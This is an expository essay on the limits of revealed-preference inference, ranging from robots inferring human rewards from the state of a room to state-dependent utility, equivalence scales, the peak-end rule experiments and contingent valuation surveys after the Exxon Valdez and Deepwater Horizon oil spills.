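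Beshears and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to the choices of experienced people. They cite evidence that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. This change probably reflects learning rather than a change in preferences. Applying the same approach to pensions would mean relying on long-serving employees, who are a select group. At the nine firms that Choi and colleagues studied, between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years, and those who expected to leave had less reason to save in the plan. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in machine learning, where an observer tries to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves that some methods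 are guaranteed to work in certain settings and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

### The stone that never moves

The behavior of a stone that never moves fits three descriptions. The stone might be indifferent between moving and lying still, in which case a constant utility function describes it. It might prefer lying still, with a utility of 1 for stillness and 0 for anything else. Or it might have no utility function, because it doesn't want anything.

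The second description works for any object. The essay *Consequentialists* points out that one can look back over everything a system has done and assign a high utility to each thing it did and a low utility to everything it might have done instead. The system has then maximised its utility at every step. Nothing in the theory requires the function to be simple, so there is always one that fits. The essay concludes that fitting a utility function can't be what makes something an agent.

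AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies to a similar argument about a creature that merely twitches, and points out that a theory can be compatible with all behaviour without making all behaviour equally probable. An observer can apply this to the stone by adding assumptions about how it would choose. Under the standard formula for noisy choice, an agent with a constant utility function picks each option with equal probability. If it could either move or stay at each of 20 moments, it would stay every time with a probability of about one in a million, so stillness would be strong evidence against indifference. But an indifferent agent doesn't have to choose at random. If it would stay where it is every time, stillness is not evidence against indifference.

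Unlike the stone, the employee may act if someone gives her a simpler form, a bonus or a deadline, and the economist can learn from her response. The basic inequality assumes that she would switch if she thought the gain was large enough. There is no reason to assume this of a stone, which is one reason not to count its stillness as a passive choice. Most people are sure that stones want nothing because they know roughly what stones are made of, and watching one for longer would not change their minds.

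### What an unbroken vase reveals

Inaction is more informative when an observer knows what would probably have happened if the person hadn't cared. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this to help robots avoid damage that nobody thought to forbid. In one example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but doesn't mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything. It sees only that she has been living with a fragile vase in the middle of the room, and that it is still intact.

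The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers the possible reward functions that Alice might have, with parameters $\theta$. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the things she could have done that would have left the room in its present state, $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

It then searches for the $\theta$ that makes the present state most probable, adjusting for how plausible each $\theta$ was beforehand. The method assumes Alice's actions follow a version of the standard formula for noisy choice.

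As a simplified example, suppose Alice has crossed the room three times. If she doesn't care about the vase, each crossing has a 50% chance of breaking it, and if she does care, she never breaks it. The probability that the vase is still unbroken is then ⅛ if she doesn't care and 1 if she does. A robot that started with even odds should now be 89% sure that she cares. If the vase had been in a corner she never passed, it would have survived either way, and the robot should have stayed at even odds.

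For this kind of inference, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as people's choice among the states they could have left it in. Its example is a clean carpet beside a paved path. If people could have walked over the carpet to get where they were going but left no footprints, they probably avoided it on purpose, and the robot should too.

Shah and colleagues tested their method in small simulated worlds, and gave the robot each world's rules and a list of features Alice might care about. The present state usually scores highest under the inferred reward, so a robot that followed this reward alone would tend to do nothing. The researchers therefore added the inferred reward to the reward for the task Alice had set. With the combined reward, the robot walked around the vase to the purple door.

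A simpler way to protect the vase is to penalise the robot for changing anything, but this went wrong when the room also contained a toy train. The robot immediately broke the train, because a moving train kept changing its position. Shah and colleagues' robot left the train alone. In another world, it found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. It also inferred that she wanted a train to keep running, because the train was working and one of its two spare batteries had gone. (The evidence fitted a dislike of batteries almost equally well, and the robot attributed both preferences to her.)

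The robot failed when the vase was far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken. Because it knew where she had started, it inferred that she would have left the vase alone whether or not she cared about it, and it walked through the vase. When it didn't know where she had started and treated every position as equally likely, it spared the vase, because her shortest route from some of those positions would have gone through it. This was the right result, but it relied on opportunities to break the vase that Alice had never had. In the first room, the same uncertainty made the robot less sure that she cared.

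The robot's inference also depends on how long it thinks Alice has been there. If it overestimates the time, an unbroken vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about vases, but two apples in a basket become evidence that she doesn't much want apples, since she could have picked many more.

Shah and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the robot knows the rules of the world, and suggest that the robot could learn to simulate the past instead. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) does this with a learned model that predicts the previous state from the present state and the action that led to it. Like the original method, it infers a reward function from a single state. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) also tries to find preferences that users haven't stated, but its robot assistant sees examples of what the user did.

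Better simulations of the past would not reveal every preference that the present state satisfies. People want the air to contain oxygen, but Shah and colleagues point out that it does so in spite of what people have done, so their method would not infer that anyone wants oxygen. They think this limitation hardly matters for household robots but could matter for more capable AI systems.

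## Circumstances the agent does not choose

A person sitting in a cold room with no heater can't choose the temperature, just as they can't choose the oxygen in the air. The temperature may still affect their other choices, for instance by leading them to put on a jumper. An observer can therefore learn how a circumstance changes what someone wants without learning how good or bad the circumstance is for them.

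### Different utilities, same choices

Let $x$ be what an agent chooses and $z$ the circumstances she doesn't choose, and let her utility be $U(x, z)$. Now replace $U$ with $f(U, z)$, where $f$ is any function that increases in its first argument. Whatever $z$ is, for any two options $x$ and $x'$,

$$U(x, z) \ge U(x', z) \iff f(U(x, z), z) \ge f(U(x', z), z).$$

The best options on every menu are therefore the same under both functions, so an observer cannot tell from her choices of $x$ which function is hers.

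Because utility is ordinal, we could earlier apply one transformation to the whole ranking. Here the transformation $f$ can differ for each circumstance $z$. It could add 100 to her utility when she is ill and nothing when she is well, which might make illness the better circumstance instead of the worse one. Her choices reveal only her conditional preferences, which are how she ranks the options when the circumstances are fixed.

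Suppose a woman spends an income of 12 on soup and bread, which cost 1 per bowl and 1 per loaf. Her utility from $x$ bowls and $y$ loaves is $xy$ when she is well and $xy - L$ when she is ill. In both cases she does best to buy six of each, because $6 \times 6 = 36$ is the largest product she can afford. The loss $L$ therefore does not affect what she buys.

| Loss from illness, $L$ | What she buys when ill | Her utility when ill | Extra income that would make up for the illness |
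|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 soup, 6 bread | 36 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 soup, 6 bread | 31 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 6 soup, 6 bread | −464 | 34.30 |

With income $m$ she buys $m/2$ of each good, so the last column gives the income that would bring her back to 36, found by solving $m^2/4 - L = 36$. An insurer or a court might want to know this figure, but her grocery receipts are compatible with every row, and even with a negative $L$, which would mean that she enjoys being ill.

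Illness might also change her tastes. If she buys eight bowls of soup and four loaves when she is ill, an observer can conclude that illness makes her want more soup. Her utility when ill might then be $x^2y$, which comes to 256. This doesn't mean she is better off than when she was well and had a utility of 36, because $x^2y - 500$ would lead to the same purchases. The observer has learned her preferences conditional on each state of health, but still can't compare how well off she is in the two states.

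She would reveal more if she could buy a cure. With $L = 5$, and no change in tastes, she would pay up to about 0.86 for it. With $L = 500$, she would pay her whole income. But once a cure is for sale, illness is no longer an unchosen circumstance, and the proof doesn't apply.

### How much a family needs

Economists met this problem when they tried to compare the living standards of different households. A government that has set a poverty line for a single adult needs an equivalence scale to work out the equivalent line for a couple with a child. The scale is the income a household requires divided by the income that would make a single person equally well off. Lind (2000), in *The Use of Household Welfare Functions to Estimate Equivalence Scales*, traces such scales back to the nineteenth century, when most were based on how many calories people were thought to need.

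Later economists hoped to estimate the scales from what households buy. One common method takes its name from Ernst Engel, who found in a study of Belgian budgets in 1857 that poorer households spent a larger share of their money on food. The method assumes that any two households with the same food share are equally well off, whatever their size. Lind repeats an objection to this. Suppose a couple has a baby, and a child benefit fully makes up for the expense. If babies consume mostly food, the family's food share goes up, and Engel's method wrongly implies that the family is worse off. (Whether babies really do have a higher food share than adults is disputed, so the method could also err in the other direction.)

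In 1979, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales identified a more basic difficulty. Budget data record what a family buys given the number of children it has, so they reveal only conditional preferences. To work out how much money would make up for having a child, an economist needs unconditional preferences, which rank combinations of goods and children. Similarly, in the illness example, a person's choice of soup when ill doesn't show how they rank being ill against being well.

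People often choose to have children, which gives an observer some evidence about unconditional preferences. Lind points out that if a couple chooses to have two children on a given income, we can conclude that they prefer two to any other number on that income. But it isn't clear what an equivalence scale should mean in that case. By the couple's own ranking, they may need no compensation, even if each of them now eats worse and has less money for clothes. A government that pays child benefit is usually more interested in the food and clothes. Using the couple's ranking also leaves out how well off the children are, and treats them almost as something the parents bought.

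Lind therefore treats family size as given rather than chosen, as most of this literature does. This makes the meaning of the equivalence scale clearer, but purchases still don't identify the scale. Let $U$ be the family's utility function, which depends on family size $z$ as well as on what the family buys. Replacing $U$ with $f(U, z)$, where $f$ is increasing in $U$, leaves the family's purchases unchanged but changes which single person counts as equally well off as the family. Lind proves that, at given prices, almost any equivalence scale is compatible with any pattern of demand that a utility-maximising household could have.

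Richard Blundell and Arthur Lewbel worked out in 1991 what purchases do identify, which is how a scale changes when prices change. Suppose a single person always spends half her budget on food, and a family always spends two thirds. If food doubles in price, the single person needs $2^{1/2}$ times as much money as before to stay on the same indifference curve, an increase of 41%. The family needs $2^{2/3}$ times as much, an increase of 59%. The scale therefore rises by a factor of

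$$\frac{2^{2/3}}{2^{1/2}} \approx 1.12.$$

If a family used to need 1.5 times as much as a single person, it now needs 1.68 times as much. If it used to need twice as much, it now needs 2.24 times as much. Budget data can establish the 12% increase common to both cases, but not which starting point was right. *Unique Equivalence Scales* describes the identifiable part, the increase, as a ratio of two cost-of-living indices.

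Governments and researchers need welfare levels, so they get them from sources other than choices. *Consumption Patterns, Inflation, and Household Welfare* (Pezer, Sologon and colleagues, 2025) reports that most applied work still uses the modified OECD scale, which dates from the 1990s. Other researchers ask people directly how well off they are. Borah and colleagues (2021) note that estimates based on demand require complex, often opaque assumptions, which makes it hard to see how the results depend on them.

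### A question that purchases can answer

Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006), in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power*, argue that the traditional question is badly posed because utility belongs to individuals, not households. They ask instead how much income a person living alone would need to reach the same indifference curve over goods that she reaches in her household. Dividing this income by the household's total spending gives what they call her indifference scale.

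Suppose a couple spends £40,000 a year, and the wife would need £26,000 to live equally well on her own, as far as goods are concerned. Her indifference scale is 0.65. Her husband's might be 0.55. The two can add up to more than 1 because the couple shares things. If each of them travels 100 miles a week by car, and they are together for half the distance the car covers, the car covers only

$$\frac{100 + 100}{1 + 0.5} \approx 133 \text{ miles}.$$

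Living apart, they would have to pay for 200.

To estimate the scales, an economist has to work out how much the couple saves by sharing and how they divide what they have. Purchase records don't show either directly. Browning and colleagues give each partner a separate utility function, add a formula for sharing, and assume that the couple's choices are Pareto efficient. They prove that purchases then generally identify the model, and apply it to Canadian data on couples and single people.

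The indifference scale avoids the old difficulty because it compares one person with herself, and only by the goods she consumes. If living with a partner makes her happier or lonelier with the same goods, $f$ changes but her indifference curves and the £26,000 do not. This makes the scale better for comparing material living standards. Chiappori (2016), in *Equivalence versus Indifference Scales*, argues that economists should now replace the traditional scales with indifference scales.

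Browning and colleagues suggest using the new question to decide how much life insurance a couple needs. If the husband dies, the wife needs enough to go on spending £26,000 a year. They acknowledge that this amount doesn't compensate her for grief or allow for any change in her tastes after his death. Juries in wrongful death cases assess the loss in standard of living separately from pain and suffering, and the indifference scale helps only with the first.

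In the illness example, the woman's purchases show that she would need an income of 12 when well to reach the indifference curve over soup and bread that she reaches when ill. This figure is the same whether $L$ is 0, 5 or 500, so it does not measure how bad the illness is.

### Bets on illness

So far the woman has known whether she is ill. If she doesn't yet know, an observer could learn something new by offering her bets on it. But her choices would depend on both how likely she thinks illness is and how much money would matter to her if she were ill, and the observer couldn't separate the two using the bets alone.

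Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she will be ill next year, and money would be worth twice as much to her then, because she would need help around the house. If a bet leaves her with $a$ pounds when ill and $b$ when well, and $v$ is the utility of money, its expected utility is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2\,v(a) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1\,v(b) = v(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(b).$$

Another woman thinks illness has a probability of two thirds and values money equally in both cases. For her, the same bet has an expected utility of

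$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,v(a) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(b) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(v(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(b)\right).$$

The second expression is always two thirds of the first, so the two women rank all bets in the same order. For small stakes, each would give up to £2 if well in return for £1 if ill. An observer who assumed that money matters equally in both cases would be right about the second woman but would wrongly think the first was too pessimistic about her health. Any probabilities above zero can be paired with weights that produce the same choices, because only the product of probability and weight affects which bets each woman takes.

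In medicine, one might want a decision to combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. This is difficult in practice because a patient's bets reveal only the product of her own probabilities and utilities, not the utilities alone.

Even if the observer knew that the first woman thought illness had a probability of one half, her bets would reveal only the weights 2 and 1. If she also loses $L$ from being ill, every bet's expected utility falls by the same amount, $\tfrac{1}{2}L$, so their order doesn't change. The same is true of insurance that pays out money, which she buys because money would be more useful to her when ill. A woman who dreads illness may therefore buy no more of it than one who would hardly mind being ill. The benefit of paying to reduce the *chance* of illness does depend on $L$, but in that case she has some influence over whether she falls ill.

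The usual way to infer a person's probabilities from her bets, which goes back to Leonard Savage's theory, assumes that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. To avoid this assumption, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also use the choices she would make if the events had some hypothetical probabilities, and require these choices to be consistent with her actual ones.

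Suppose the woman says that, if the chance of illness were one half, she would give up £2 when well for £1 when ill. The hypothetical odds are even, so money must be worth twice as much to her when she is ill. Suppose that in real bets she would give up only 50p for £1 when ill. If $p$ is the probability she really assigns to illness, then

$$\frac{p}{1 - p} \times 2 = 0.5,$$

and $p$ is 0.2.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this procedure doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it depends on an arbitrary hypothetical probability. It finds that an alternative system, which Karni and Schmeidler originally designed in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), does. In the later version, published in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a person also ranks lotteries whose outcomes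 combine an event with a prize, such as being ill with £1,000 or being well with £200. Her rankings of these lotteries and of ordinary bets must agree whenever the event is held fixed. Together, the two sets of rankings give a unique probability, except for events in which she doesn't care what prize she gets.

Rankings of this kind would also reveal $L$, because they compare being ill with being well. They are the unconditional preferences that Pollak and Wales found missing from budget data. But nobody can offer the woman a lottery over being ill and being well, so the observer has to ask her what she would choose and believe her answer. I think this is reasonable, but it goes beyond revealed preference, because the extra information comes from what she says rather than what she does.

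In other cases Savage's assumption is harmless. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, imagine someone betting on a coin that has just landed heads three times. She prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, she must think the probability of tails is more than 7/13, or about 54%. Before any tosses, she preferred the second bet. She seems to believe that tails is now "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. Her bets also fit the theory that she thinks the coin is fair but has more use for money when tails follows three heads, though few people would take that theory seriously.

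Knowing about her mistake helps the observer interpret less obvious choices. After three heads, she chooses a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she expects tails, she is probably trying to get oranges, and so probably likes them more than apples. An observer who thought she considered the coin fair would find her choice perverse, because it gives her less fruit. Inferring her preference for oranges requires assuming that the coin doesn't affect how much she wants money or fruit, which nobody could assume about illness.

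### The menu as a circumstance

People don't usually choose their menus either. A menu can affect how well off someone is even when it doesn't affect what they take from it, for example by tempting them with something they resist. Kőszegi and Rabin treat the menu as the unchosen circumstance. They show that any record of choices, however large, is compatible with any of the menus making the person happiest, even if she always chooses rationally.

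To prove this, suppose that on every menu the option she takes has a utility of 1 and every other option has a utility of 0. If we add 2 to the utility of everything on any one menu, she still takes the best option from each menu, but she is now happiest with that menu.

Kőszegi and Rabin's most extreme example is a person who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. Suppose her utility would then be 3. If she can choose between death and cake, she gets a utility of 2 from cake and 1 from death, so she always chooses cake, as everyone else does.

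An observer might try to find out by letting her choose between menus, one with only death on it and one with both death and cake. She will choose the menu with cake, but this doesn't settle the matter, because death is avoidable if she can choose the menu. She would be happiest with no way of getting the cake, and the observer can't offer her that as an option without giving her a way to get it. Adding choices between sets of menus, and so on, runs into the same problem.

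In this case, we can use common sense and assume that people don't want to be doomed. Economists have long assumed, more generally, that an option is worth the same whatever the other options are. Kőszegi and Rabin think such assumptions are often mild enough that economists' conclusions still hold, but they point out that these are still assumptions about what makes people happy, and that no amount of choice data can test them.

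The assumptions are less safe for temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer, who defended the view that economics should ignore mental processes, have a model in which someone who would be better off without the option of candy may reveal this by choosing a menu with only an apple. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who would be happier if a shop had no candy, but would feel like a weakling if she removed it herself. She never avoids shops that sell candy, so her choices are the same as those of someone who likes candy and isn't bothered by temptation. If a town were deciding whether to ban candy from school shops, it would matter which kind of person was more common, but the town couldn't learn this from their choices.

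A similar problem arises when people care about what they believe. Suppose someone's happiness is $h(q)$ when she thinks there is a probability $q$ that a film star has checked into a drug clinic. An observer who sees whether she reads the gossip pages may learn whether she would rather know or stay uncertain, but not whether she hopes the story is true. Adding $kq$ to her happiness, for any positive or negative $k$, doesn't change what she reads. If she reasons correctly, she can't expect the news to move her estimate up or down on average, so the extra term has the same expected value whether or not she reads it.

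Envy is a more serious case. In experiments that Kőszegi and Rabin cite, most people who could choose how to divide money with a stranger preferred $11 for themselves and $25 for the stranger to $10 each. They may not mind having less than other people, or they may mind a great deal but mind depriving a stranger of $15 even more. If the second is true, they would be happier if the experimenter handed out $10 each, though they would never choose it. Likewise, someone who always shares may enjoy sharing, or may only feel guilty when she doesn't and wish nobody had given her the opportunity.

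Some evidence suggests that people do mind when others have more. In a 1989 survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people reported less satisfaction with settlements of a dispute that gave the other side more, even when their own share stayed the same. Later surveys have found that people in the same material position tend to be less satisfied when their neighbours are richer. Some economists put more trust in the experiments, because the choices involved real money and Loewenstein's questions were hypothetical. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is a mistake, at least when the aim is to learn which situations make people better off. The experiments measure what people do when they choose the division themselves, whereas someone with a richer neighbour usually didn't choose that difference in wealth.

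## Felt experience and values that leave no trace in behaviour

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use the case of a man with severe amnesia to separate two meanings of "utility". The man has two toasters. The right-hand one works normally, but the left-hand one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, so the shock clearly hurts, but by the next morning he has forgotten it and is as willing to use the left-hand toaster as the right. Decision utility is the utility function that accounts for his choices, and it is the same for both toasters. Experienced utility is how good or bad something feels while it lasts, and it is much lower for the left-hand toaster.

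Savage's test would correctly show that this man is indifferent between the toasters, because a one-cent bonus would get him to use either one. An observer would go wrong only by inferring from his indifference that the toasters were equally good for him.

Economists have traditionally relied on decision utility alone for two reasons. The first is Pareto's objection that nobody can measure pleasure accurately. The second is that measuring it is unnecessary, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. The toaster example is a problem for the second reason. Few people forget everything overnight, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that people with normal memories make similar mistakes.

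### Adding up moments

Calling a choice a mistake in this sense requires a way to compare whole experiences. Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, the pleasure or pain of a single moment. A person can report it as it happens, for example by moving a sliding knob. A rating of zero means the moment is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They then ask how to combine the moments of an episode into its total utility.

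They propose three axioms. Adding a neutral period to an episode doesn't change its total utility. Raising instant utility at any moment doesn't lower the total. And if an episode has two parts, replacing one of them with something of higher total utility improves the whole. They prove that these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

$$\int v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and has $v(0) = 0$. The function is there because a report of −6 may be worse than a report of −3 without being twice as bad. If the gaps between reports are meaningful, one can leave out $v$ and simply add up the reports. Either way, a moment counts the same whether it comes early or late, and adding a painful period to an episode can never improve it.

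One objection to the third axiom is that whether a strenuous walk is a good way to spend the afternoon depends on whether one played tennis that morning. Kahneman and colleagues reply that how the walk feels will already reflect the morning's tennis. This reply works only if the reports capture everything relevant about each moment, and if the episode is independent of others that might come before or after it. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that episodes meeting both conditions may be hard to find.

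People judge past episodes by a different rule. In one experiment, they saw discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They thought that the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, though the second contains the whole of the first and another five minutes of discomfort. Adding up the ratings gives 15 for the first series and 19 for the second. Averaging the worst rating and the last one gives

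$$\frac{8 + 8}{2} = 8 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{8 + 4}{2} = 6,$$

which matches the order people gave. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule.

People also judge their own pain mostly by its peak and its end, and hardly by how long it lasted. Patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the procedure as a whole. These ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak and end discomfort, but only 0.03 with the procedure's length. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined studies of this peak-end rule and found that its effect is large and stronger than the effect of duration.

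### The cold-water experiment

A bad memory for pain matters more if it affects what people choose next. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested this on 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but lasted another 30 seconds while the experimenter, without telling him, let the water warm to about 15 °C. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. Each then chose which trial to repeat.

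Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. On a discomfort meter that ran from 0 to 14, the average was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the last 30 seconds of the long one. For 21 students it fell by two points or more, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and five of them chose the long trial. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, since a student who felt no improvement had roughly the same peak and ending in both trials. In a repeat of the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

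The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus more, so its total utility is lower whatever the function $v$ is. This makes the result fairly robust, because it doesn't depend on precise measurements of pain.

The students had agreed to keep a hand in the water during both trials and could not control its temperature. They chose afterwards, when they could compare only their memories of the two trials. An observer who saw only that choice would infer that the long trial had been less unpleasant. People's choices about whether to repeat something they went through passively can therefore be misleading about how it felt.

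What the students remembered about the trials' duration had little to do with which trial they chose. Forgetting may have played some part, since six thought the long trial was the shorter one and nine noticed no difference. One student compared the two lengths after choosing and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Another possibility is that they wanted a better memory and thought it worth 30 seconds of extra pain. Kahneman and colleagues reject this because nobody mentioned any advantage of the long trial. They also believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have taken it instead of keeping his hand in the slowly warming water. If so, his choices would conflict, since he would stop at 60 seconds when given the chance but later ask to repeat the longer trial. An observer could detect this conflict from his choices alone, but would need other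 evidence, such as readings from the discomfort meter, to tell which choice was the mistake.

In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of the patients, without telling them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than the minutes before it, and on average this group remembered the procedure as less bad. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory of the procedure, but that patients who had been through both versions would generally ask for the longer one. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference a doctor should follow.

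### Options people have never tried

The students could draw on memories, but someone who has never tried an option has to guess whether she would like it. If she guesses too high, she tries the option and is disappointed, which corrects her guess. A guess that is too low goes uncorrected because it keeps her from trying the option.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied this with a shopping game that 646 people played online for 10 or 20 rounds. In each round, a player had 3 or 6 units of money to spend on bread and whichever of ten fictional fruits were in stock. Each item cost 1 unit. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but the player saw only a guess at it, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some versions of the game and 49 in others. She learned a fruit's true value once she bought it. Players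 were paid for their points at the end.

Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points but the player guesses 55. She buys bread, worth 65, and loses 10 points each time. If the fruit is worth 55 and she guesses 75, she buys it and loses 10 points only once, because she then learns its value.

Only 16% of those who played 10 rounds tried every good, compared with 50% of those who played 20. In the longer game, 42% of players left at least one fruit that was better than bread untried, yet three quarters of all players tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Their guesses were right on average at the start, but by round 20 the average guess about an untried fruit was about 15 points too low.

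Delaney and colleagues point out that we should expect a player who has stopped experimenting to choose steadily whether or not she knows what she likes, so steady choices don't show that she does. The problem was worse for players with less to spend, 27% of whom tried everything, compared with 36% of the others. If real shopping works like this, poorer people's purchases are a less reliable guide to their tastes than other people's. A default that gets someone to try an option could then make her later choices better evidence of what she likes.

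The experiment shows what would happen if people had to learn their tastes. It gives no evidence that people don't already know them, since the experimenters assigned the players' "tastes" as numbers. Psychologists have found many systematic errors in how people predict their own happiness, but people seem to predict fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. The experiment also made learning unusually easy, because a single purchase revealed a fruit's exact value. Even so, players sometimes bought a fruit they knew was worth less than another one on sale, so not every loss came from bad guesses.

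### What trips to a lake can reveal

People also care about things they never buy, use or visit. Someone in Ohio may want the coast of Alaska to stay clean without ever intending to go there. She may want future generations to enjoy it, or her concern may be what Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* calls "a simple expression of stewardship". Economists call the value she puts on the coast non-use value, or passive-use value.

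For places people do visit, economists can often work out a value from travel. The method needs an assumption called weak complementarity, which the economist Karl-Göran Mäler introduced in the 1970s. It requires some purchase that goes with the place, such as a trip, and it says that a person who makes no trips doesn't care what condition the place is in. If $x$ is the number of trips, $y$ the money she has left for other things, and $z$ and $z'$ are any two conditions of the place, then

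$$U(0, y, z) = U(0, y, z').$$

There must also be some price at which she would stop going.

Suppose a woman's utility in pounds from trips to a lake is

$$U = y + ax - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2,$$

where $a$ is 10 if the lake is clean and 6 if it is polluted. She makes one more trip as long as it is worth more than it costs, so at £2 a trip she goes 8 times a year if the lake is clean and 4 times if it is polluted. She would stop going altogether at £10 a trip if it were clean and at £6 if it were polluted.

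At a price where she never goes, weak complementarity says that cleaning the lake is worth nothing to her. An economist can therefore start from there and measure how much she gains as the price falls to £2. Her gain is the area between her demand curve and the price, which is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 8 = 32 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 4 = 8$$

for the clean and the polluted lake. Cleaning the lake is worth the difference, £24 a year.

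Now suppose she also likes knowing the lake is clean, and this is worth $K$ pounds to her whether she goes or not. Cleaning the lake is now worth $24 + K$ to her, but she makes as many trips as before at each price, so $K$, like the loss $L$ in the illness example, doesn't affect her choices. Weak complementarity avoids this problem by assuming $K$ is zero, but we can't test that assumption from her trips. For the woman in Ohio, who would make no trips at any realistic price, $K$ is the whole value of cleaning the lake.

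Donations to environmental charities provide some evidence about $K$. A donation suggests that a person cares, but not donating is weak evidence that she doesn't. Her £20 would hardly change the state of the lake, and if enough other people give, she gets a clean lake anyway.

### Surveys after two oil spills

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. An estimate based on lost recreation days there put the direct damage at about $4 million. Few Americans had ever visited the Sound, but a federal court ruled that same year that people could be owed compensation for lost passive-use value. The State of Alaska wanted to measure that loss. Economists like to say that passive use "leaves no behavioral trace", so the state's researchers asked people directly (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent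 Valuation and Lost Passive Use*).

Their method, contingent valuation, describes a choice that people could face and asks what they would do. Carson and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. In a 40-minute interview, people learned about the damage and about a programme that would prevent another such spill, then voted for or against paying a given one-time tax for it. When two designs seemed equally sound, the researchers chose the one likely to give the lower estimate. For instance, they left out photographs of oiled birds and counted "don't know" as a vote against. They estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill.

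The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes the survey that the US government and the Gulf states commissioned afterwards. Interviewers spoke to 3,656 randomly selected adults, who voted on a programme to prevent the same damage in future. Each person saw one of five tax amounts and one of two lists of damage. The shorter list covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and the longer one added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

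| One-time tax | Voted for, shorter list | Voted for, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

If people vote truthfully, a vote for the programme at $135 means that it is worth at least $135 to the voter, and a vote against means that it is worth less. The votes therefore put a lower bound on the average. With the longer list, 28.1% would pay at least $435. Another 6.5% would pay at least $265 but might not pay $435, so the bound counts them at $265. Continuing down the table, and counting those who refuse to pay $15 at zero, gives

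$$435(0.281) + 265(0.065) + 135(0.034) + 65(0.108) + 15(0.089) \approx 152.$$

The researchers' own estimate is $153 per household, or $17.2 billion across about 113 million households. A separate study, based on trips people made or gave up, estimated the lost recreation at $661 million. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the survey concerns a future spill and includes some recreation, but most of what people said they would pay for seems unrelated to anything they do at the Gulf.

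About $122 of the $152 comes from people who voted for the programme at the highest tax, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they would really have paid $435.

### The dispute over survey answers

In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), the economist Jerry Hausman argues that such numbers are worthless. When he criticised the method in the 1990s, he was "dubious but somewhat more optimistic" than his co-author Peter Diamond. Two more decades of research persuaded him that it was hopeless. According to the OECD, he has three main objections. People may say they would pay more than they actually would. They ask for far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. And their answers often vary too little with the amount on offer, so that saving many lakes seems worth hardly more than saving one.

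Hausman concludes that many people have no stable preferences about these things and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". They may be undecided between deep-water corals and $135, but the survey requires them to vote anyway. He would give the surveys "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solve these problems, and would rely instead on Congress or on experts who estimate the cost of repairing the damage.

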